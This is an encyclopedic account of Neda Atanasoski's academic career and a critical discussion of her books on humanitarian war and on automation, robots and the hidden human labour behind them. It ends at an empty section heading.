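# Neda Atanasoski: career and work, from UC Santa Cruz feminist studies to the University of Maryland

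## Who is Neda Atanasoski, and how did her academic career develop?

Neda Atanasoski is a scholar of race, gender and American power who writes about war, human rights, robots and artificial intelligence. At the University of Maryland, College Park, she chairs the Harriet Tubman Department of Women, Gender, and Sexuality Studies. She is also associate director of education at the university's Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute (AIM), according to her official biography, the University of Maryland's *Neda Atanasoski*. She wrote *Surrogate Humanity* (2019), a book about machines that stand in for human workers, with Kalindi Vora, now a professor at Yale. At AIM, she coordinated the launch of two undergraduate degrees in AI, as Weiss (2024) reported in *Finding the Humanity in AI*.

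Atanasoski trained in critical race and feminist studies rather than in science and technology studies, she said on the podcast *The Good Robot*, in an interview Mackereth published as *Neda Atanasoski on AI, Racial Capitalism and Labour*. Her first book was about war. Her writing on AI therefore mostly concerns how people imagine, sell and justify machines, and who does the work around them, with little on how the machines work internally.

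Critical race and ethnic studies is the study of how race is made and used in law, culture, labour and empire. One of its standard topics is "colourblindness", the idea that a fair society pays no attention to race. A student in the field might ask what effect that idea has in a country where schools, housing and wages already differ by race, and whom it helps.

### Education

Atanasoski earned a bachelor's degree in political science and French at the University of Minnesota, according to the UC Humanities Research Institute's *Neda Atanasoski*. She then earned her master's degree and doctorate at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). The institute describes the doctorate as a PhD in cultural studies from the literature department, while the University of Maryland lists it as "Literature and Cultural Studies". Its formal name was probably just literature, the degree on the title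 page of Kim's *U.S. Racial Imaginaries* (2006), a dissertation from the same department under the same adviser.

That adviser was Lisa Lowe, a literary scholar who writes about colonialism, immigration and Asian American culture. In the acknowledgements to *Humanitarian Violence* (2013), Atanasoski credits Lowe with the advice "to think nonintuitively" and says it is central to the book. The book's structure reflects this advice by treating the Vietnam War, the Soviet–Afghan War and the wars in the former Yugoslavia as parts of one American story.

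Four other scholars sat on her committee. Winnie Woodhull studies feminism and the French-language literature of North Africa, and Shelley Streeby studies American popular culture and empire. Jack Halberstam, whom the book names as Judith, is a theorist of gender and sexuality. Martha Lampland is a sociologist who studies Hungary during and after socialism. Atanasoski thanks the four as a group, without saying how each one helped her. She is more specific about Denise da Silva, a philosopher of race who ran a reading group at San Diego. Atanasoski wrote in 2013 that she was still struggling with questions the group had raised.

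Atanasoski began the research in the years just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, out of what she calls an urgent need to criticise the way the United States wages war. She published parts of it well before the book. An article in the *Journal of American Culture* in June 2006 covered American multiculturalism and the reconstruction of Eastern Europe, and a chapter in a 2007 collection on monsters covered Dracula and the 1999 NATO bombing of Serbia and Kosovo.

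The common idea in this early work is racialization, the process by which people come to treat a group, a belief or a kind of work as the mark of a lesser kind of person. Atanasoski is mainly interested in belief. She argues that during the Cold War, Americans thought of the Soviet Union as Russian and therefore white, so communism set the enemy apart where skin colour could not. This stretches the ordinary meaning of racialization, since people can give up a belief but not their ancestry, and much in her first book depends on whether the stretch is fair. Her argument draws on a view of the human that she attributes to her training. She told Mackereth that humanity is "a sliding scale", on which people can become fully human in the eyes of others and can lose that standing again.

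### Fellowships and a period at Stony Brook

In her acknowledgements, Atanasoski also thanks colleagues at three more universities, without giving dates. She spent a postdoctoral year in the film and media studies department at UC Santa Barbara, where her mentor was Lisa Parks, who studies satellites, television and the physical equipment behind the media. She thanks Parks for putting her in touch with other researchers on the culture of Central and Eastern Europe. At Stony Brook, a campus of New York's state university, she worked in comparative literature and cultural studies, and she says she is most grateful to her colleagues Ira Livingston, Krin Gabbard and Jackie Reich.

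Atanasoski held the UC President's Postdoctoral Fellowship at UC Berkeley. Her mentor there was Saba Mahmood, an anthropologist known for her work on pious Muslim women in Cairo and for questioning whether secular government is as neutral between religions as its defenders say. Mahmood helped her develop her ideas about religious difference as Atanasoski began turning her dissertation into a book. Mahmood's influence is clear in the book, which treats American secularism as a set of beliefs that its adherents try to spread. Vora was in Atanasoski's writing group that year.

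The fellowship exists to bring more people into faculty careers at the University of California. More than 400 faculty across the system have taken part in it, according to the President's Postdoctoral Fellowship Program. It also carries a hiring incentive, which UC Santa Barbara describes as five years of partial salary support. Atanasoski next took a post at a UC campus, though she does not say in her acknowledgements whether the incentive played any part.

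### Feminist studies at UC Santa Cruz

Atanasoski arrived at Santa Cruz in 2008, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Teaching and Administrative Staff* (2014), which matches her own reference in 2013 to "these last five years" there. Her department, feminist studies, had unusually many well-known scholars for its size. UC Santa Cruz's *Feminist Studies* (2013), the department's page in the course catalogue, lists the activist and philosopher Angela Davis and the theorist of science Donna Haraway as emeritae. Karen Barad, whose fields include feminist theory and the philosophy of physics, was among the active professors. Atanasoski, then a junior scholar of war and film, thus worked among people who had long treated science as a subject for feminist criticism.

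Atanasoski says a workshop on her book manuscript, organised by her colleagues Anjali Arondekar and Gina Dent, pushed her to reconceive the project. Another colleague, Felicity Schaeffer, who studies migration and border technology, read drafts at the last moment and later became her co-author. A campus working group on human rights shaped the final chapter, on the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Atanasoski draws much of her evidence about American wars from what American audiences watched, and a faculty research grant paid for a return visit to the television news archive at Vanderbilt University.

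Another grant, for 2010–2011, paid for a working group called "Imperial Legacies, Postsocialist Contexts", which she convened with Vora. In 2012 she worked with Vora again in a twelve-week residential research group of the same name, on a fellowship from the UC Humanities Research Institute.

"Postsocialist" usually describes countries such as Romania that once had socialist governments, but Atanasoski applies it to the whole world after the Cold War, including countries that never had such governments. The anthology she edited with Vora, *Postsocialist Politics and the Ends of Revolution* (2022), therefore covers Romania and China as well as Scandinavia and the United States. Most of its chapters first appeared in a special issue of the journal *Social Identities*, which biographies date differently. The University of Maryland's *Department Welcomes New Chair* (2021) gives 2017, while *Neda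 Atanasoski*, a contributor's page in the journal spheres, gives 2018. The later year seems right, since the wiki Monoskop's entry *Neda Atanasoski* gives it along with the volume and issue number.

Atanasoski was an associate professor by September 2013 and still one in September 2016, according to UC Santa Cruz's course catalogue (*Feminist Studies*, 2016). By July 2018 she was a full professor (*Feminist Studies*, 2018). In 2013 and 2016 her listed interests began with "New media and film" and ended with Central and Eastern Europe. The 2018 list began with "Race and technology" and no longer included film. But she was already writing about technology in 2009, when she published an article on the internet and the rights of Roma people in Central and Eastern Europe.

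Racial capitalism, the view that capitalism has always depended on ranking people by race, became a central term in this later work. The example she gave Mackereth was a billboard she used to pass on the bridge between Oakland and San Francisco. It advertised Grubhub, a food delivery app, with a picture of a little robot and a joke that self-delivering food was still in testing, while the company relied on low-paid gig workers. On its own, the billboard is evidence about class more than race, since low-paid workers of any race would fit the story. Her argument about race rests on history. She says designers expect machines to take over jobs that enslaved people, servants, immigrants and wives used to do, and that the low value placed on that work carried over.

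### The ethnic studies programme

In June 2014, UC Santa Cruz announced a new bachelor's degree in Critical Race and Ethnic Studies (CRES), to begin that autumn. Ten departments contributed courses, from anthropology and history to psychology and film, according to *UCSC to offer new B.A. degree in Critical Race and Ethnic Studies* (2014). Atanasoski was one of the principal faculty in the first year, as was Christine Hong, a scholar of Asian American literature and American militarism, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Critical Race and Ethnic Studies* (2014).

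Accounts of how the programme began all mention students but differ in emphasis. In its announcement, the university cited long traditions of faculty work and student engagement. The Center for Racial Justice, which Atanasoski helped to found, says that student activism created the programme. CRES became a full department in 2021, which UC Santa Cruz (2022) attributed to rapid growth and to advocacy by students and faculty. Students clearly wanted the programme. The center described CRES as the fastest-growing major in the Humanities Division, and UC Santa Cruz's *Campus launches first Black studies minor* reports that undergraduate demand also led to that minor, which CRES offers.

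According to UC Santa Cruz's *Critical Race and Ethnic Studies* (2018), students in the major learn how ideas of race arose and changed in the United States and elsewhere. They also examine present-day ideas such as multiculturalism and postracialism, the belief that race no longer matters much. Atanasoski's own work closely overlaps with these topics. Multiculturalism is the main target of her first book, and the hope of a postracial future is a main target of her second. Miki Arlen, a graduate of the program, told UC Santa Cruz about coming to study literature and adding CRES as a second major in the third year, after hearing about it from Hong. Arlen described the field as "a shifting of perspective" that makes room for voices often missing from history classrooms.

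Atanasoski directed CRES around 2019, judging by her contributor's page in *spheres*, which lists her as its director and includes *Surrogate Humanity* among her books. By the time of the 2021 podcast interview, she was the former director of CRES and was chairing feminist studies. Maryland's notice introducing her that September mentions neither position and describes her only as a professor in both fields.

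### A research centre and a journal

Atanasoski was founding co-director of the Center for Racial Justice at UC Santa Cruz, which the university gave seed money in 2019. CRES teaches undergraduates, while the center focuses on faculty and graduate research and on public events, at a university where most students are people of color. Its early plans, which may not all have been carried out, included an artist in residence, a summer institute, and an activist in residence who would teach an undergraduate course and hold office hours. The center also planned to work with groups beyond the faculty, including the Amah Mutsun Land Trust, an Indigenous organisation.

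Atanasoski also edited *Critical Ethnic Studies*, the main journal of the Critical Ethnic Studies Association. Her co-editor was Hong, according to the Science & Justice Research Center's *SNU in the World Winter 2023 Participant Bios*. The University of Bonn's *Neda Atanasoski*, written for her visiting professorships in 2024 and 2025, calls her co-editor, but the University of Maryland now says she serves on the journal's "editorial collective". The journal may have reorganised its editing, or the Bonn page may repeat an older biography.

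### The move to Maryland

The University of Maryland announced Atanasoski as the new chair of its women's, gender and sexuality studies department on 8 September 2021. Her interview on the Good Robot podcast came out at about the same time, and its web page still listed her as chair of feminist studies at Santa Cruz. Two weeks later, *Neda Atanasoski guests on the Good Robot podcast!* (2021), a University of Maryland notice about the interview, called her "our new Chair". By early 2023, Hong was both chair of CRES and director of the Center for Racial Justice at Santa Cruz.

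## What does "Humanitarian Violence" argue?

In *Humanitarian Violence: The U.S. Deployment of Diversity* (2013), Atanasoski argues that the United States came to justify its wars by presenting itself as a country that had overcome racism and could rescue others from intolerance. She draws mostly on novels, travel books, news broadcasts, films, speeches and websites.

### From skin to belief

The argument begins with the European empires of the nineteenth century, which justified their rule by ranking Europeans above other races. After 1945 the United States could not easily do the same, because it wanted the support of newly independent countries in Asia and Africa and was embarrassed by racial segregation at home. Atanasoski draws on the historian Mary Dudziak, who found that the federal government worked hard from 1946 to the mid-1960s to tell the world a story of American racial progress.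 The United States came to present its diversity as a qualification for leadership. Americans pictured communist countries as places that crushed human difference, and wrongly imagined the Soviet Union as ethnically uniform.

FBI director J. Edgar Hoover warned in 1950 that communists were "not always easy to identify". The danger was in what people believed, which nobody could see. In Atanasoski's account, Americans transferred this way of thinking after 1989 to nationalists and religious believers whom they considered intolerant, and could then see war as a way to protect diversity.

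Atanasoski's best support for extending racialization from bodies to beliefs is *Balkan Ghosts* (1993), a travel book by the American journalist Robert Kaplan. Kaplan writes that Croats and Serbs come from the same Slavic race and speak the same language, so he looks to religion for the difference between them. He then treats Orthodox Christianity and Islam as the source of a mentality that has held whole peoples back for centuries, much as older books treated race.

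The same chapter, which reuses part of her 2006 article, gives an example of what Americans wanted from writers in a diverse country. Andrea Lee, a Black American journalist, published *Russian Journal* in 1981 and mentioned her race in only one entry. John Leonard, reviewing it for the *New York Times*, wanted to know more about what it was like to be Black in Russia. In the same article, he reviewed a white American's book on Russia without mentioning that author's race.

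Atanasoski calls the resulting form of power "postsocialist imperialism". It combines repeated wars with international courts, both directed in the name of human rights at places that Americans and Western Europeans judge too intolerant to be left alone. It is postsocialist because the fall of the socialist states removed a rival idea of justice that put social and economic rights beside civil and political ones. Humanitarian militarism, or war justified as rescue, is its military side.

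The phrase "collateral damage", which became popular in the 1990s as a term for civilians killed in American military action, illustrates her argument. If a war is against a dictator or a creed rather than a people, then the civilians it kills are no part of its purpose. Their deaths under bombing count as a regrettable side effect of ending atrocities by militias, not as atrocities themselves. An obvious objection is that ethics and law have long distinguished between killing civilians on purpose and killing them while aiming at something else, whatever anyone's race or religion. Her criticism is strongest where the target was itself full of civilians, as when NATO bombed the Belgrade headquarters of Serbian state television in April 1999. At least 120 civilians were working in the building, by her account, and sixteen died.

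### Vietnam and "Heart of Darkness"

Many Americans came to see the Vietnam War as a crime, and Atanasoski thinks their outrage helped make later humanitarian wars possible.

Her model is Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* (1899), in which an English sailor, Marlow, travels up an African river to fetch Kurtz, an ivory agent who has put severed heads on stakes outside his compound. The book helped turn British opinion against Belgian cruelty in the Congo, but Conrad believed in the British Empire, and his African characters are mostly background to a European's moral crisis. When the dying Kurtz says "the horror", Marlow calls it a moral victory. Recognising their own cruelty makes the Europeans feel better about themselves.

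She finds the same pattern in how Americans remember photographs of Vietnam. In 1968 Eddie Adams photographed South Vietnam's police chief shooting a prisoner in the street. Antiwar protesters used the picture as evidence of what America's allies were doing. Decades later, it had become a tribute to the American press and conscience. In a book of Adams's work, the journalist David Halberstam treated the ability to tell such cruelty from goodness as a sign of enduring humanity, and the broadcaster Bob Schieffer recalled that there had been virtually no censorship.

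Francis Ford Coppola's *Apocalypse Now* (1979), which moves Conrad's story to Vietnam, has a similar problem. Coppola meant it as an antiwar film, but he shot it in the Philippines, a former American colony, where the production paid six hundred local workers a dollar a day and rented helicopters from the dictator Ferdinand Marcos. Marcos's forces repeatedly called the helicopters away to fight rebels. A 1991 documentary about the production focuses on Coppola's own fear of failure and madness.

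Atanasoski prefers work that implicates the person behind the camera. In Peter Davis's documentary *Hearts and Minds* (1974), for example, a Vietnamese man notices the crew and says, "First they bomb as much as they please, then they film." She also admires Jessica Hagedorn's novel *Dream Jungle* (2003), about an American film crew in the Philippines, which treats the filming as a kind of conquest.

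All this is good evidence that some Americans later took comfort from having been ashamed. But Atanasoski goes further, saying that criticism of the Vietnam War was "necessary" for the humanitarian wars of the 1990s. These sources can't establish that. Vietnam also made Americans reluctant to fight. And if protest and silence serve empire equally well, it is hard to think what evidence could count against the claim.

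### The Soviet–Afghan War on American television

In Conrad's story, the company's manager faults Kurtz for his "unsound" method but still wants the ivory. Atanasoski thinks American leaders treated Vietnam much the same way. Under Ronald Reagan, the United States sent weapons to guerrillas fighting communist governments, changing the method but not the aim. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, the guerrillas there, the mujahideen, seemed ideal allies. William Casey, the director of the CIA, said it usually looked as if "the big bad Americans are beating up the natives", but this time the Russians were doing it.

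Religion was central to how Americans described the war. President Jimmy Carter said that an atheistic government was trying to subjugate an Islamic people. Reporters presented the fighters' faith as their best weapon. Some dressed as Afghans to cross the closed border. Dan Rather of CBS appeared in a local hat and coat with his face darkened, and another reporter, Richard Pauli, dyed his blond beard black. Atanasoski argues that the costumes suited a policy of secret aid because they kept visibly American bodies out of view.

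Her most convincing example is Steve McCurry's photograph of a green-eyed refugee girl in a camp in Pakistan, which *National Geographic* put on its cover in 1985. Another scholar, Rae Lynn Schwartz-DuPre, had argued that the girl's veil made her seem inferior to American viewers and that her "European" eyes made them care. Atanasoski replies that this interpretation applies post-2001 attitudes to 1985. When the picture appeared, American journalists were praising Afghan piety, so viewers more likely saw the worn, slightly burnt veil as a sign of what the Soviets had done to a religious people.

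In 2002 McCurry went back to look for her with a television crew, an FBI investigator and iris-scanning technology. By then the Taliban had become the enemy, and the programme treated the veil as what hid her. The team found her, learned that her name was Sharbat Gula and photographed her face again. McCurry was frustrated that she had first asked her husband's permission to lift her burqa. The programme described the refugees as victims of a 23-year-old war but did not mention that the United States was expanding its campaign in Afghanistan.

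The comparison works well because it involves the same woman, photographer and magazine seventeen years apart, while the meaning of the veil changed along with America's enemy. It doesn't show that the photograph persuaded anyone to support either war.

### Dracula and the bombing of Serbia and Kosovo

On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Serbia and Kosovo, then a Serbian province with a large ethnic Albanian majority. The Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, had revoked the province's autonomy ten years earlier, and fighting between his forces and Albanian guerrillas had driven an estimated 200,000 Albanians from their homes. President Bill Clinton showed television viewers a map and told them that Kosovo lay on a "major fault line" between Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and that "ancient grievances" were among the ingredients for a larger war.

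Atanasoski rejects the idea that ancient hatreds caused Yugoslavia's wars. She points to the loss of foreign loans when the Cold War ended, and to politicians in several republics who stirred up nationalism to protect their own power. She then uses Bram Stoker's *Dracula* (1897) to explain why the idea of ancient hatreds appealed to Americans. She had published part of this reading in 2007.

Stoker's Dracula and NATO's intervention against Milošević have several parallels. The count comes from a landscape where old violence persists, and he speaks of the shame of "Cassova", the medieval Serbian defeat by the Ottomans. The men who hunt him come from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. They illegally break into houses and tombs, and justify themselves with a typed record of the vampire's crimes. NATO was also an alliance of Western countries acting outside the law, since it had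 no approval from the United Nations Security Council. It used satellite images and refugees' testimony to build a case against Milošević.

The comparison is clever, but there is little evidence of any influence. One of her main examples, the vampire film *Van Helsing*, came out in 2004, five years after the bombing. Another is a web project by the Yugoslav Canadian artist Tamara Vukov, who put stills from the silent vampire film *Nosferatu* on the screens of an imaginary NATO cockpit. Vukov's project shows that a critic of the war saw the resemblance, but it doesn't show whether Clinton's speechwriters or the television networks ever had vampires in mind.

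Officials and broadcasters openly compared events in Kosovo to the Holocaust. CBS cut from Albanian refugees to old footage of Jews on their way to death camps. ABC announced a countdown to when no Albanians would be left in Kosovo. The press also reported a secret Serbian plan of expulsion called "Operation Horseshoe", though Atanasoski notes that nobody produced the document. She argues that the Holocaust comparison appealed because it cast Americans as rescuers, whereas a comparison with the killing of Native Americans would have cast them as perpetrators. That is plausible, but the Holocaust was also the obvious comparison for people watching civilians being put on trains in Europe.

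### The tribunal's website and a missing photograph

The United Nations Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia in 1993 to try people for war crimes. Atanasoski sees it as the legal counterpart of humanitarian war. Her chapter on it focuses on the prosecution of wartime rape, which feminists had campaigned for. She argues that the court required a kind of faith, because people in the Balkans had to accept its idea of a common humanity, founded on tolerance and law, before the rest of the world would see them as fully humane again.

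She uses two parts of the tribunal's website as her example. "Voice of the Victims" presented testimony from victims of the wars, and "Statements of Guilt" presented admissions by perpetrators. Together they resemble a story of redemption, in which the injured speak, the guilty confess and the court gives meaning to both. A visitor could come away feeling that justice had been done without learning much about why the wars began or what the survivors still lacked.

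Atanasoski contrasts these pages with *Images from the Corner*, a documentary by the Bosnian director Jasmila Žbanić about a woman wounded in wartime Sarajevo. Žbanić refuses to show an existing photograph of the injured woman. Viewers therefore can't look at it, feel horror and perhaps think better of themselves for feeling it, as they usually do with such pictures. Instead, they have to wonder about the photographer and their own wish to see the picture. Žbanić's refusal echoes the complaint of the Vietnamese man in *Hearts and Minds* about how easily filming followed bombing.

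The contrast is a little unfair to the tribunal. A director can protect someone's dignity by withholding a picture, but a court can't convict anyone without presenting evidence. Testimony also differs from a photograph of an injured person because witnesses choose at least some of their own words. Her criticism applies better to the website, which selected and arranged the testimony for the public, than to the trials.

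### What close reading can show

Atanasoski uses close reading throughout. She examines the wording, framing and omissions of a text or image, then compares it with others from the same period. This is a good way to find out how people justified a war and which deaths they noticed. It is much less useful for finding out why a government went to war, which would take records of what officials knew, wanted and argued about in private.

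Many people believe that Kaplan's *Balkan Ghosts* first persuaded Clinton to stay out of Bosnia and later encouraged him to bomb Serbia. A book that can support both decisions doesn't explain either very well. Kaplan said much the same in his own defence, arguing that Clinton wanted an excuse to do nothing in 1993 and inspiration to act in 1999. Atanasoski replies that culture and policy can't be separated so neatly, and that such books shape what seems moral or even thinkable. That is probably true, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the books caused a war.

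Atanasoski also discusses the political scientist Piers Robinson's attempt to measure how news coverage influences governments. He compared several crises of the 1990s and concluded that sympathetic coverage could help push uncertain governments into using air power, but he found no evidence that it could make them send ground troops. Atanasoski objects that he treats the media and the state as separate, when the armed forces were by then supplying journalists with stories. The objection is fair, but Robinson's approach, unlike hers, could have shown that coverage made no difference.

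Oksana Dudko's favourable Ukrainian review, *Humanitarne nasylstvo, abo Krytyka amerykanskoho imperializmu* (2020), in a journal of feminist and queer studies, raised none of these problems. Dudko praised Atanasoski for combining literature, photojournalism and film, and stressed that she does not portray the United States as an evil empire. She read the book as a call for a humanitarian ethics that makes it possible to care for people outside the West without turning them into objects.

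### The case for intervention

Among defenders of American power, Atanasoski most often answers Michael Ignatieff, a writer and professor of human rights. He argued that only the United States had the military strength to deter attackers and rescue their victims. He called American dominance "empire lite" and described free markets, human rights and democracy as its "grace notes".

Recent events gave him a strong case. Outside powers failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. The war in Bosnia went on for three years before NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 and a peace agreement followed. In Kosovo, people were already fleeing, talks had failed, and Russian and Chinese opposition blocked the legal route through the Security Council. Someone who accepts all that Atanasoski says about American vanity could still think that bombing was better than waiting, because rescuers with mixed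 motives and a flattering picture of themselves can still save lives.

Atanasoski argues in part that defenders of American empire such as Ignatieff use a story of progress to obscure the country's origins in slavery. This isn't quite fair to Ignatieff, who says in a passage she quotes that American democracy "began in slavery". They disagree about whether later reforms have earned the country any moral authority.

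Her practical objections are more important. She notes that the agreement Milošević refused to sign would have given NATO forces access to all of Serbia, which any government might have resisted. She puts the dead at about 1,500 civilians and 10,000 Yugoslav soldiers. She also writes that the air strikes displaced most of the refugees, which is doubtful. Most fled after the bombing began, but Serbian and Yugoslav forces were expelling them, and in 2009 the tribunal convicted five senior officials for their part in that campaign. She also cites an argument that the bombing destroyed the opposition to Milošević inside Serbia, but he fell from power in October 2000.

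Her best objection is about precedent. If powerful countries may ignore the Security Council whenever they judge a cause to be humane, nobody can hold them to account when they judge badly. The United States invaded Iraq without the council's approval in 2003, although its main public argument was about weapons. The objection is serious, but it leaves open what else would have protected the Kosovo Albanians in the spring of 1999.

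There are also good arguments for the tribunal. Antonio Cassese, its former president, said that it was needed to restore "peaceful and normal relations" among people who had lived under terror. Trials place guilt on individuals, which makes it harder to blame a whole nation. Dudko says the court set an important precedent by singling out sexual violence as a crime against humanity, though she also reports Atanasoski's complaint that it made Western morality the only acceptable basis for peace. Atanasoski calls the tribunal "perpetual", but it had already announced plans to finish its work when she wrote, and it closed in 2017. Her criticism that it was close to one side is stronger. The tribunal indicted Milošević during NATO's bombing campaign, and its prosecutor later declined to open an investigation into the bombing.

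### Drones and the war at home

The Kosovo chapter also contains much of Atanasoski's writing on military technology from before she turned to robots. NATO pilots kept to 15,000 feet and flew more than 31,000 missions without losing anyone in combat. Satellites guided their missiles, and remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator searched for hidden targets. Similar technology also helped to make the case for bombing. American news programmes showed aerial photographs of what officials said were mass graves, many of which nobody ever confirmed. She adds that some of the equipment used to police the border with Mexico came out of an effort to "perfect electronic warfare" after the defeat in Vietnam.

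The epilogue, "Beyond Spectacle: The Hidden Geographies of the War at Home", discusses drones, mass surveillance and the April 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. These subjects test an argument based largely on famous pictures. American television covered Vietnam and Kosovo heavily, whereas drone strikes and the collection of phone and internet records mostly happen out of public sight. The Boston bombing was highly visible and happened in an American city. The bombers were two brothers with family roots in Chechnya, which Atanasoski had listed with the Balkans as places Americans imagined as trapped in ancient hatreds.

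## How did she come to write about robots with Kalindi Vora?

Atanasoski and Vora's interest in socialism led them to write about robots. Vora belonged to Atanasoski's writing group during the fellowship year at Berkeley, though it is unclear when they first met. In *(Re)thinking Postsocialism* (2019), an interview with Lesia Pagulich and Tatsiana Shchurko, they say they became friends by talking about India and the former Yugoslavia. In both places people looked after each other informally, out of a commitment to society at large, and grey-market trade sometimes connected the two regions. Atanasoski and Vora concluded that the link was socialism, which had influenced newly independent countries outside the Soviet bloc as well as Eastern Europe.

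Vora studied work that richer people buy from poorer ones, often across borders. Her book *Life Support* (2015) covers domestic service, customer care, the trade in human organs, and surrogacy. When she began researching surrogacy in 2008, she spent several months at a clinic in north India. The surrogates there insisted that the parents would naturally owe them lasting support, since money could not repay what they had given. Under the contracts, though, a surrogate was a temporary worker with no place in the family's life after the birth.

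Atanasoski and Vora's first joint project was a working group they started in 2010. It grew into the residential group of 2012, which they remember as lasting ten weeks rather than twelve. Eight other scholars took part, according to the UC Humanities Research Institute's *Imperial Legacies, Postsocialist Contexts*. The group asked how theories about former colonies and theories about former socialist countries could inform each other, especially on race, gender and labour, and its work had little to do with technology.

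Atanasoski and Vora published their first article on machines, *Surrogate Humanity* (2015), in the feminist science journal *Catalyst*. At the time, they planned to subtitle the book "Race, Technology, Revolution", and the word "revolution" connects the two projects. Socialist and anticolonial movements had used it to mean a change in who holds power. By 2014 the American social theorist Jeremy Rifkin was predicting that networked devices and 3D printers would make many goods nearly free and release hundreds of millions of people from paid work. Atanasoski and Vora wanted to know what happens to politics when people expect technology to bring about a revolution.

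This work overlapped with Atanasoski and Vora's special issue of *Social Identities*, which became their 2022 anthology. They had trouble finding a journal for it and blamed a belief among American academics that nothing was left to say about the end of socialism. The issue came out online in May 2017 and in print in winter 2018, which is why the biographies give two dates. One contributor, Erin McElroy, wrote about evictions in the Bay Area during the technology boom and also told them about Alfred, an errand service that became one of their main examples.

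The notes to the 2015 article suggest what each of them brought to it. They cite Vora's book for the idea that some people count as creative while others do work that anyone could do, and Atanasoski's *Humanitarian Violence* for the idea that Americans treat the success of women and minorities as proof of progress.

### Drones and the Bay Area

Atanasoski gave Mackereth two reasons for turning to technology. One came from her research on war, in which she noticed that drones were at first marketed as a humanitarian technology. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who criticizes this reasoning, explains that it treats drones as humanitarian because they save the lives of the side that flies them. Atanasoski had already written about drones in the epilogue to her 2013 book.

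The other reason was what she saw in the Bay Area, where she lived while finishing that book. Technology companies were bringing enormous wealth to a region known for being exceptionally liberal, while displacement and homelessness grew around her. She told Weiss much the same in 2024. She was recalling this years later, but her account fits the dates of her publications.

One of the first people she and Vora interviewed for the book was Debbie Douglas, who curated an exhibit on the history of robotics at the MIT Museum. Douglas told them that part of the job was giving robots good publicity, because people had long been afraid of them. Atanasoski concluded that whether a technology seems "good" depends partly on marketing.

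### From a dull job to a hidden worker

Atanasoski and Vora's central argument starts with proposals to give machines the jobs that people call dull, dirty or repetitive. David Rose, a designer at MIT, wanted "enchanted objects", such as a pill bottle that sends a text message when its owner forgets a dose. Atanasoski and Vora compare these objects to the magic brooms that do the apprentice's chores in Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*.

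They then ask who used to do these jobs, which leads to the history that Atanasoski saw behind the Grubhub billboard. The work of enslaved people and servants gave other people free time, and people still look down on such workers. Terry Gou, who ran the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, joked about preferring a million robots to a million workers, saying that human beings are also animals and that managing a million animals was a headache.

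Finally, people still do much of the work where customers can't see them. Atanasoski gave Mackereth an example from the scholar Curtis Marez. In the early twentieth century, American farming fairs celebrated machines that would supposedly replace Mexican farmworkers, but automation increased the need for deskilled workers to labour beside the machines.

Atanasoski and Vora use the term "surrogate human effect" for the way machines that stand in for workers make some people seem free while hiding the labour of others. Schnepf explains in *Disenchanting Technoliberalism* (2021) that they adapted the idea from Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of slavery. In Hartman's account, the master's freedom depended on the captivity of the enslaved. Atanasoski and Vora call the belief that technology will bring a free, post-racial future while existing hierarchies of labour stay in place "technoliberalism".

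The start-up Alfred won a well-known competition in 2014. For $99 a month, a subscriber got a helper who bought groceries, picked up dry cleaning and had the house cleaned. The company called every helper "Alfred". Subscribers could send in a photograph of their house keys for copying and never meet the person who used them. The journalist Sarah Kessler, who tried the service, worried about unfair labour practices but thought coming home to finished errands sounded "amazing". The two founders, both women with demanding jobs, said the idea came from meeting in their building's laundry room, frustrated. Atanasoski and Vora point out that Black, Asian American and Latina women had long done such work in white homes.

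Alfred is good evidence that customers enjoy not seeing a servant, but weaker evidence about automation, because no machine did the laundry. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which the company jokingly called "artificial artificial intelligence", is a better example. Employers post small tasks there, such as sorting pornographic images or matching similar products, and workers around the world do them for a few cents or dollars each. Shoppers see only a website that seems to sort itself.

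Atanasoski and Vora call this work racialized because it supports an idea of freedom and leisure that grew out of imperial rule. They don't claim that only people of colour do it. By their definition, a white student in Ohio who sorts pictures for Amazon is also doing racialized work, and it is hard to see what facts about the workers could count against the claim. Their note on the people who remove disturbing images from social media offers better evidence. The journalist Adrian Chen found that a new American moderator at a large company could earn more in an hour than an experienced Filipino moderator earned in a day.

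They are also unclear about whether machines replace people. Rifkin described a Philips factory in the Netherlands that used robot arms to match the output of its Chinese plant with a tenth of the workers. Atanasoski and Vora treat the wish to replace those workers as a kind of racial violence, but in the same passage they call human labour "an irreplaceable commodity".

### Does automation hide workers or replace them?

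In 2021 Atanasoski pointed to the separate lines for delivery workers at some Whole Foods supermarkets as a sign that self-driving cars were not delivering groceries. Robots now deliver some meals, including for Grubhub on several American university campuses, though people still pack the food and help robots that get stuck. Human couriers still make most deliveries.

Robotaxis are harder for the argument to explain. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car can't interpret a situation, a remote worker advises it. Waymo told US senators in February 2026 that some of these workers were in the Philippines, as Atanasoski and Vora would have predicted. But it also said about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time, for about 3,000 cars. People also clean, charge and repair the cars, but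 most of the human work of driving is gone.

The argument applies much better to products that don't yet work well. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They alleged that the company said AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand. Later that year the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household robot. For chores Neo hadn't learned, an employee could put on a headset and control it remotely. This is close to what Alfred did, except that the worker acts through a robot and 1X was open about the worker's role.

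AI agents fit the argument worst, because they can now do long programming jobs without a person secretly doing each step, and programming is well-paid work that few people would call servile. A 2015 BBC quiz that Atanasoski took rated professors very unlikely to lose their jobs to robots and administrative assistants highly likely to. Schnepf notes that by 2020 a literary scholar was citing a warning that people with graduate or professional degrees would be almost four times as exposed to AI as those with only a high school education. The history of servants and slaves explains much less about which jobs are at risk if those jobs include law and programming.

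People still do a lot of unseen work to train these systems, by labelling data and grading answers. Some of it is badly paid, as Atanasoski has pointed out about workers in Kenya. But by 2025 companies such as Mercor were also hiring doctors and lawyers to do it, often at professional rates. On Mechanical Turk somebody has to do each new task, whereas a trained model can use what it learned from one person's answer millions of times, so hidden workers can help build a machine that really does replace others.

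### Bias and "feminist AI"

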